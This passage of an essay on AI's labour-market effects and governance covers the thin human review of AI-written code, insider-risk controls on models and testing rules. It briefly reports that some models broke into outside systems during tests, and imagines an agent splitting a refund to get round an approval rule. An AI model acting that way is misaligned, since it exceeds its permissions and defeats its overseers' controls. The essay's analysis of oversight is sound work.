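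Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. There are at least two possible explanations, and the payroll data can't show which is right. The pandemic may have damaged young people's education and made graduates less attractive to hire. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

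The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026) argues. In the payroll data, exposed jobs for young people gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have lost about 30 points since. A return to normal after over-hiring can explain the first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It doesn't easily explain the other 17, especially since the gap kept widening after interest rates started to fall.

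The 19% probably overstates what happened in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's gap could have been zero. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed jobs. Some of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's changes to how it weights the survey.

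Dominski and Lee (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, in a version updated with data through the first half of 2026. Employment of under-30s in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the change in exposure, and by 10% among those without a college degree. Total employment in these occupations did not change significantly. They note that part of the gap exists because the healthcare and other in-person services they use for comparison kept hiring young people. The unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer people are entering them.

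### What Danish firms did with chatbots

None of these American figures separates firms that use AI from firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could separate them in Denmark because the national statistics office there can send a survey to any resident's digital mailbox and link the answers to tax records. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers.

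The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. If adopters' pay rose by 6% after chatbots arrived and similar non-adopters' pay rose by 5.5%, the estimated effect of the chatbots would be half a percentage point. The actual estimates for earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. The result held for daily chatbot users and for each of the 11 occupations.

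Work was still changing. About 40% of workers had used chatbots where the employer did nothing to encourage it, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged use, provided its own chatbot and offered training. About 8% of users without employer support and 17% of those with it had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. These are small examples of the new work on which the reinstatement effect depends. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the earlier version of the study, reported average time savings of only 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users spent that time on other parts of their job, so a large effect on salaries would be surprising.

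Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but there were too few of them to affect the average. People who move to better-paid occupations would do well even without a chatbot, so the 12 points can't all be credited to AI.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots accounted for no more of it than firms that hadn't. If AI were replacing junior workers directly, adopters should have cut their hiring most. Something else that happened in both countries, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may be responsible.

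AI could still explain the American decline despite the Danish result. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors may stop hiring them before it buys any AI tools. Workers at firms without a chatbot policy often use chatbots anyway, so the comparison group isn't free of AI. The Danish data also stop at the end of 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks with little help. But around two-thirds of the American payroll gap had opened by then, so the date alone doesn't reconcile the two studies. The Danish result is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the American decline in the period both studies cover, but it is weak evidence about 2025 and 2026.

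Comparing Denmark with the United States is also a poor test of whether institutions affect the outcome. The Danish team chose Denmark partly because hiring and firing cost employers little there, as in the United States, and it expected the findings to carry over. The two studies can be compared on young people's employment, where their results went in the same direction.

### The missing white-collar jobs

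A November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, gives a larger estimate of the decline in hiring. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, wrote it with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

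The 1.5 million shortfall depends on a forecast, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count of jobs. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If the forecast assumed growth 0.3 percentage points a year slower after 2019, it would give about 32.7 million jobs today, and the shortfall would shrink by nearly half. An ageing population or slower growth in office work could easily make that much difference without any AI.

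Higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring are other possible causes, according to the report. The second matters a great deal because the comparison starts in April 2023, after two years of heavy hiring. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below the average for 2021 to 2026, while elsewhere it hardly changed. We would expect this if AI were replacing junior work, but the difference is small, and industries that use AI also tend to be the ones that over-hired.

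*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for training and similar programmes, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Because the group was founded to help displaced workers, it has a reason to find that workers are being displaced. Its partners sell AI and would probably prefer it to find fewer, so it's hard to say whether these interests would lead it to overstate or understate displacement.

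### Workers' share and output per hour

Labour's share of income has reached a record low in the United States. Workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which was 53.0% in the third quarter. The gap between 53.0% and 49.6% therefore does not show a fall in labour's share.

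The decline started decades before ChatGPT and sped up after 2000. Economists blame several things besides computers, including trade with countries such as China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, and the rise of very large companies that need few workers for each dollar they earn. Part of the decline is due to accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their income as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as pay.

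The recent drop in labour's share has more to do with AI, though perhaps not with automation. Corporate profits reached 13.2% of domestic income, compared with 9% in the year before the pandemic, and technology companies made much of that profit by building and equipping data centres. Suppose an economy earns 100 and pays 52 to workers. If chipmakers then earn another 4 in profit with hardly any extra staff, labour's share drops from 52% to 50%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. A chip boom and the replacement of office workers would both lower labour's share, but they call for different responses, and the boom may pass once competitors enter the market.

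Productivity should help to separate the two, since machines that do people's work well should raise output per hour. It rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (The 3.6% in the title is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate.) Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The latest year's growth is therefore ordinary for a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Something else must have started the improvement, plausibly the disruption of the pandemic, when many firms reorganised and workers changed jobs.

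If AI caused the whole difference between the two rates since November 2022, which is a generous assumption, its contribution was about 0.7 percentage points a year, or between 2% and 3% in total. Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 1.0% over the latest year, about half as fast as productivity. But pay has trailed productivity for decades, so this gap isn't a sign of AI either.

### Telling good management from an early date

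The evidence so far is consistent with institutions affecting outcomes in ways that nobody can detect yet. If adopting a chatbot changes earnings by less than 2%, a policy that halved the effect would change them by less than one percentage point. The Danish study couldn't reliably detect a difference that small, even though it had better data than almost any other study. The lack of visible differences between countries is therefore weak evidence that management doesn't matter, and the decline in junior hiring in the United States is equally weak evidence of bad management.

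Robots give some idea of how long this might take. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers, so the 0.42% fall in wages was about their whole national effect over those fourteen years. Economists found it only by comparing hundreds of local areas. AI is spreading faster and to many more occupations, so its effects should be easier to find if they are large. But Dominski and Lee note that their data cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for only two quarters.

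Economists first need to establish whether firms that use AI heavily hire fewer juniors than similar firms that don't. They can't use ADP's records for this because the firms in them are anonymous, but an update of the Danish study could provide the evidence. If adopters' hiring still resembles other firms' in the data for 2026, the decline in junior hiring probably has another main cause. If adopters have cut their hiring, economists can check whether the cuts are smaller in countries with strong unions or good vocational training. Similar cuts everywhere would support the view that competition determines the outcome.

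Following the people who weren't hired would also help. A 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer is evidence that markets adjust if they become a well-paid electrician, but not if they end up waiting tables. Researchers would need several years of earnings records to see which outcome is more common.

A policy change in one place would be a better test than a comparison of whole countries. Boak reports that RAISE US is starting its programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Researchers could compare young workers there with those in similar states, if they also collect data from before the programmes began. The four states weren't chosen at random, and governors who sign up early may be doing other things for workers too. Even so, the comparison would hold federal law, interest rates and the available AI models constant, which the comparison of robots in America and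 Germany could not do.

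## What good management requires of companies

Judging whether a particular company manages automation well requires evidence from inside the company, which employment figures don't provide. Software development is the best place to look because programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone else, and their tools record who wrote each change, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. A company that gives programming to AI wants more useful software, but it also has to keep track of what that software does. So far, the evidence shows that the amount of code has grown much more than the amount of finished software, and that people are checking a shrinking share of the code.

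### Redesigning the work around the tool

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people install).

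The figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases aren't quite comparable. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents working alone can't publish a release. Excluding those agents, the increase in commits is 140%, which is still much larger than the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of production in which the two count equally, this gives

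output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where everything starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, whereas doubling both the code and the human work doubles it. Different weights would move the ceiling but not remove it.

A company that keeps buying better coding tools will therefore soon gain very little unless it also changes what happens after the coding. According to Eastwood, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. But releasing more software may not be worth much either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in some of the large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They couldn't observe the software that companies write for themselves, where managers have more say over what gets built and used.

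Managers can't raise output with an order alone. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. But output hardly changed when the order was given. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising for months as they used it more.

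Some of the doubling had other causes. The main estimate of AI's effect, which compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, was a 46% increase in output. The gain was much larger in code started since 2022 than in older code, where the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. Engineers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. This was a favourable case because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools. The case fits Acemoglu's argument in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require organisational changes, further investment and training.

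### Checking as much as the tools produce

The extra output did not raise the share of reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones), but the company had also changed how it checked the work. It was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

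These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Of these, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with human comments rose from about 39 to 65, so the reviewers as a group were doing more careful work than before but still falling behind.

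Reverts are also a weak measure of quality. Engineers revert a change when they notice something wrong with it, and they are less likely to notice if nobody has read it. Reverts don't capture security holes that no one has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, but the results so far would look the same if quality were declining slowly.

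The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among heavy users of agents, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%. In early 2024, before they had agents, the same group's rate was only about 50%, so some of them already tended to skip review.

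Anthropic has the same problem in a more extreme form. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value. Human review has become a bottleneck, so Claude now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

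Anthropic estimated that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is useful, because those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but most would still have been missed. Anthropic presents the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the estimate doesn't measure how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote, where author and reviewer may have the same blind spots. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and benefits if customers believe it makes them much faster, so its admission that people can't keep up with the reviewing is more credible than its figures for output.

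*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper covers AI research, but the idea applies to any automated work. It defines oversight as understanding a process and using that understanding to control it, so a reviewer who approves changes without reading them adds no oversight. A company with enough reviewers can still leave a gap if it decides their time is better spent on other work.

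Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, each change needs half an hour of review, and the reviewers have 50 hours. There is no gap. Output then grows eightfold while review capacity only doubles:

oversight needed = 800 × 0.5 = 400 hours  
oversight achieved = 100 hours  
oversight gap = 300 hours a week

The reviewers can either check a quarter of the changes properly or spend seven and a half minutes on each. If 2% of changes are faulty and a proper review catches 80% of the faults, 0.4 faults a week escaped before output rose eightfold. There are now 16 faulty changes a week. Reviewers who properly check a quarter of the work catch about 3 of the faults, so about 13 escape, 32 times as many as before. An automated reviewer that caught a third of those 13 would still let more than 8 through.

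AI that made fewer mistakes would reduce the need for review. In this example, the share of faulty changes would have to fall from 2% to about 0.06% to get back to 0.4 escapes a week. AI may become that reliable at some kinds of work, but a company can only find out by checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how staff divide their time, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often errors get past review. They also see ways AI could narrow the gap. For example, agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, whereas employees would not tolerate this.

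### Keeping people who can judge the work

More hours of review help only if the reviewers can judge what they read. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation weakens that ability. In industrial plants, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so the job then requires more skill than it did before automation. A company's human supervisors therefore become less practised as it automates more of a process.

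Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval without comment may likewise not show that the reviewer was paying attention.

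Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that former manual operators had and the next generation would not. Software companies similarly rely on reviewers who learned to judge code by writing it, and employers are now hiring fewer young people into the jobs where they would learn this. Experienced people can also lose track of their work. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

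*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and concluded that the problems Bainbridge described had persisted even as the technology became faster and more reliable. Not all of them apply to programming. A reviewer always has changes to read, so boredom from watching a quiet screen is not the main danger. Loss of skill is much more relevant, because people understand a system best when they work on it.

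Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. A software company could have engineers write some important changes themselves, and have juniors review code with someone experienced. It could also slip known faults into the review queue and count how many the reviewers find. Bainbridge warned against staging extra failures in a plant because operators would stop trusting the system, but some distrust is useful in code reviewers. All these measures take time away from output. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice. Managers are unlikely to welcome that expense when nothing has gone wrong for years.

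### Checking decisions instead of changes

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that when people can't read every change, they check the decisions that changes have to satisfy. The proposal covers any agents that produce more than engineers can verify, not only superintelligent ones. For example, a shop might decide that every refund above £500 needs a manager's approval. A person approves that rule once, and an automatic check then compares every change with it. Decisions are short and far fewer than changes, so the human work no longer grows with output.

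Companies also have to keep their records up to date. If a change relies on five recorded facts and each has a 5% chance of being stale, about 23% of changes (1 − 0.95⁵) rely on at least one stale fact. If each fact has a 1% chance of being stale, about 5% of changes do. Gholinejad found that about half of 452 popular GitHub projects contained a file of instructions for coding agents. In the typical file that named locations in the code, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist. A wrong location suggests that nobody is maintaining the file, although the instruction itself may still be right.

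We can test the idea on the team above using Gholinejad's model and his illustrative figures. When people read all 100 changes a week and caught 80% of the problems, about 4.5 changes built on stale facts got through each week. With 800 changes and only 200 of them read, about 145 get through. If the company cuts the share of facts that are stale to 1% and runs an automatic check on every change that catches 90% of the problems, the number falls to about 4. In theory, the company could have eight times the output with slightly fewer of these errors than before.

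Gholinejad has not measured whether the method works, and the case for it depends mostly on the 90% figure. In his released tool, the agent itself does the review against the records, so the check is only as good as the agent. The method also can't catch a fault that breaks no recorded decision. For example, an agent that splits a £900 refund into two £450 payments follows the shop's rule but defeats its purpose. A person who read the change would probably spot this.

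Bainbridge raised an older objection to indirect supervision. If a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" when a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. People who stop working on the code may also lose the knowledge they need to write good rules for it. The proposal is therefore more promising as a way to reduce how much code people read than as a way to replace human review. A company could use automatic checks to approve routine changes and have people review those that affect money, security or personal data. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads.

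### Limiting access and keeping a brake

Some faults will get past any check, so a company also has to limit the damage an agent can do. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, as they already treat employees with access to important systems. According to Financial Express' *Insider risks*, he argued this not "because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)* had made the same comparison in June for American government agencies, whose insider-risk programmes did not yet cover AI.

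Banks have long prevented the clerk who prepares a large payment from also approving it, however honest the clerk is. Nadella wants companies to separate a model's intelligence from its authority in the same way. In an example from Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*, a model could recommend a transaction but not carry it out. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists his seven principles. Among other things, a model should not be able to extend its own permissions, a different model or an independent mechanism should help verify high-impact actions, and every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. Microsoft sells AI and could profit if companies follow this advice, but the advice is ordinary security practice and is sound regardless of who gives it.

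Microsoft had taken a different approach in September, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and that neither the company deploying it nor the user can override this. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model must also fail a task if it can only finish it by breaking a rule. That rule matters because several developers' models had broken into outside systems during tests that year. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that models must communicate in ways people can understand. Bainbridge had made a similar recommendation for plant computers, even where a method that was harder to understand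 would be more efficient.

The code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, which is a matter of alignment. Microsoft had not trained any model on the code when the draft appeared, and it plans to start using a revised version in 2027. Nadella's controls are for when such training fails. A company that uses someone else's model can't inspect how it was trained, so it has more reason to rely on the controls.

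Tight limits on an agent reduce the time it saves. If an agent proposes 200 payments a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours. If only the largest 10% need approval, the checks take one hour, but the company accepts some risk on the rest. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because a thousand copies of one model might make the same mistake at the same moment, which two clerks seldom do.

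Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, which he compares to an emergency brake. But an agent can send thousands of emails before anyone has read the first, so the company also needs automatic cut-offs, such as a limit on refunds per hour. Stopping can also do harm. If a payroll system halts halfway through, someone has to know how to pay the remaining staff without it. If nobody does, managers will hesitate to stop the system.

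Bainbridge considered the same problem in plants that can fail within seconds, before an operator can work out what is happening. She concluded that they need reliable automatic protection, whatever it costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, the company should not build the plant.

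## What good management requires of governments

A company can check its own AI systems, but it can't make a rival do the same, and it has little reason to support people it never hired. Governments can require those checks and support those people. They can share the gains and losses from automation mostly through taxes and benefits, and a legislature can correct a bad tax the following year. Controlling dangerous systems means inspecting them and sometimes forbidding them, and a mistake there may be permanent.

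### Taxes on tokens and robots

Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write and that AI companies count to measure usage. In the August essay, he argued that the tax code favours machines. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot at once as a business expense.

The payroll tax does favour machines, but the write-off mostly doesn't. Suppose an American firm can pay a worker $50,000 a year or buy a machine that costs $50,000, does the same job and lasts a year. The firm can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, which saves it 21% in federal corporate tax. It also owes payroll tax of 7.65% on the wage, or $3,825, and can deduct that too:

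worker: ($50,000 + $3,825) × 0.79 = $42,522  
machine: $50,000 × 0.79 = $39,500

The machine is about $3,000 cheaper, entirely because of the payroll tax. The result is the same for a machine that lasts five years if the firm writes it off at once, because the firm then deducts the cost when it spends the money, as it does with wages. The write-off becomes a subsidy mainly when the firm borrows to buy the machine and also deducts the interest.

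A 7.65% tax on machines would therefore match the payroll tax on workers. But it wouldn't save the job of Gates's $20-an-hour worker if a robot could do it for $10 an hour. With payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53 an hour, so the tax on the robot would have to exceed 115% to make the worker cheaper.

Gates's argument about revenue is stronger. He pointed out in 2017 that the government taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too*. On a $50,000 wage, a single American without children pays roughly $3,800 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer each pay $3,825 in payroll tax. If a machine replaces the worker, who then finds no other job, the government loses about $11,500 a year, minus any extra tax paid by the machine's maker and owner.

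The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called the 2017 proposal "protectionism against progress", according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). Robert Seamans of New York University argued more specifically that the tax would discourage investment and, where robots help workers do their jobs, lead to less hiring and slower wage growth. Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that a country made richer by AI can afford a little inefficiency. This answers Summers better than it answers Seamans, whose point is that the tax could hurt the workers it is meant to help.

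The tax would sometimes make the economy more efficient. In the earlier example, a $35 machine replaces a $40 worker whose work is worth only $30 elsewhere, and a tax of just over 14% would prevent that wasteful purchase. But a tax office can't tell it from a useful one. Gates wants to spare beneficial uses such as medicine and education, but a hospital may use the same model to help its nurses and to replace its receptionists. The tax is therefore a poor way to decide which jobs survive, though at a low rate it would be a reasonable way to raise money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the token tax has gained some support on Wall Street.

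### Jobs reserved for people

Gates's more unusual proposal, "Human Reserved", would keep machines out of some work even after they can do it. He compares it to a nature reserve, land that a society could build on but chooses not to. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* describes permanent and temporary forms. His candidates for human work include childcare, jury service and, in the essay, telling a patient that a disease is incurable. Temporary protection would go to people who can't realistically change careers, such as a 55-year-old construction worker. In teaching and health care, people could use AI but would stay in charge.

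The temporary form has a better economic case than it might seem. If the $10 robot takes the $20 worker's job, the economy spends $10 an hour on the robot and gains whatever the worker does next. If that work is worth $15 an hour, the economy is $5 an hour better off. If the worker is 55 and never works again, the economy spends $10 an hour to replace someone who was available anyway. The employer would make the switch in both cases because it saves money.

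Axios lists the practical problems of reserving jobs for people: who decides which jobs qualify, what stops companies from cheating, and what happens when foreign competitors automate the same work. The last problem is the most serious, but it depends on whether the work can be imported. Childcare can't be, but if a country reserved bookkeeping for people, its firms would soon buy it from abroad. Every occupation would also have a reason to lobby for protection, and the best-organised ones would probably get it before those that need it most.

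Gates told Axios that even in "a very extreme form" of the proposal, he couldn't get the share of reserved jobs above 40%. According to GeekWire, he had been trying to reach that figure with Claude's help, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work. By his estimate, then, the proposal would leave most jobs unprotected.

### Support for people who lose work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to soften the change. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for better government data on displacement, incentives to keep people employed, and long-term income support if AI permanently lowers demand for labour. Like Gates, he accepts that such policies are inefficient and expects gains from AI to cover the cost.

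One of these incentives is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a scheme covers half the loss for two years, a paralegal who goes from $60,000 to $40,000 receives $10,000 a year. People get the money only once they have a new job, which encourages them to find one. The scheme also costs little if AI displaces few people. The United States had a small scheme of this kind for older workers who had lost jobs to imports, but Congress let its authority to accept new workers lapse in 2022. The best objection is that wage insurance can't help people who never got a first job, and so far the decline has mainly been in hiring young people.

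Retention credits, which are tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, have the same gap and also subsidize jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 50, and a credit of $2,000 per retained worker persuades it to keep 25 of them. The government pays $1.95 million for 975 workers, or $78,000 for each job saved. A credit for hiring beginners would fit the evidence better, although employers would also claim it for beginners they were going to hire anyway.

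If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, neither measure will be enough, and Amodei suggests a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. The main objection is cost. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. If the government took 40% of any additional income that AI created, AI would have to raise output by about 25% to fund the payments.

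Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments of their own. A later government would find it harder to take away property than to cut a benefit. But at a return of 4% above inflation, an income of $12,000 a year requires $300,000 per person, so the accounts would have to start decades before people need the income or stay small.

Neither kind of payment replaces what people get from work besides money. Amodei thinks purpose ultimately matters more than income, but doubts that policy can provide it directly. This is the best argument for Gates's reserved jobs.

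Gates warns that it will be too late to act once people have lost their jobs. He is right about institutions, which take years to build. But a government can pass wage insurance now and spend very little until people need it, whereas a high token tax or a reserved occupation imposes costs from the first day. Since nobody has yet measured large losses from AI, it makes sense to start with policies whose cost rises with the damage.

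### Testing models, with the power to block them

In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He compared the most capable AI models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they pass an outside inspection.

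Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published alongside the essay, explains whom the rules would cover. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in California's law. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up that trained a model with that much computing but earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous the model. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on what models can do may then make more sense.

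Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. An independent evaluator would read the uncensored report, question the company, examine its best models and publish a review of whether the company's conclusions are sound. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

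Amodei wrote in the essay that the government should have the power to block or deter a release. The framework is more tentative, offering several options and suggesting that governments could start with a lighter version. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer or forbid further releases if its reports were missing, its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could also restrict models already in use in extreme cases.

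In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) extended the plan to what companies do before a release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". The other two principles concern speed and include a possible waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

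A company can use a model on its own code and systems months before any customer sees it, so an inspection just before release comes too late to cover that use. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended that evaluators inside the companies check how developers monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. GovAI wants these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear process for reporting serious concerns.

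### What is law and what is voluntary

The United States already has a federal testing scheme, but companies don't have to take part. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

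Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers already had voluntary agreements with a federal testing centre, CAISI, that covered biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

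"The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates told GeekWire. He asked what threshold the government was examining and what it would do when a model crossed it. The order answers the first question, but in a form the public can't see. It specifies no consequence for crossing the threshold except that the model qualifies for a voluntary scheme. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. That pressure may well work on a company that sells to the government, but it is weakest when a company has the most to lose from an honest test.

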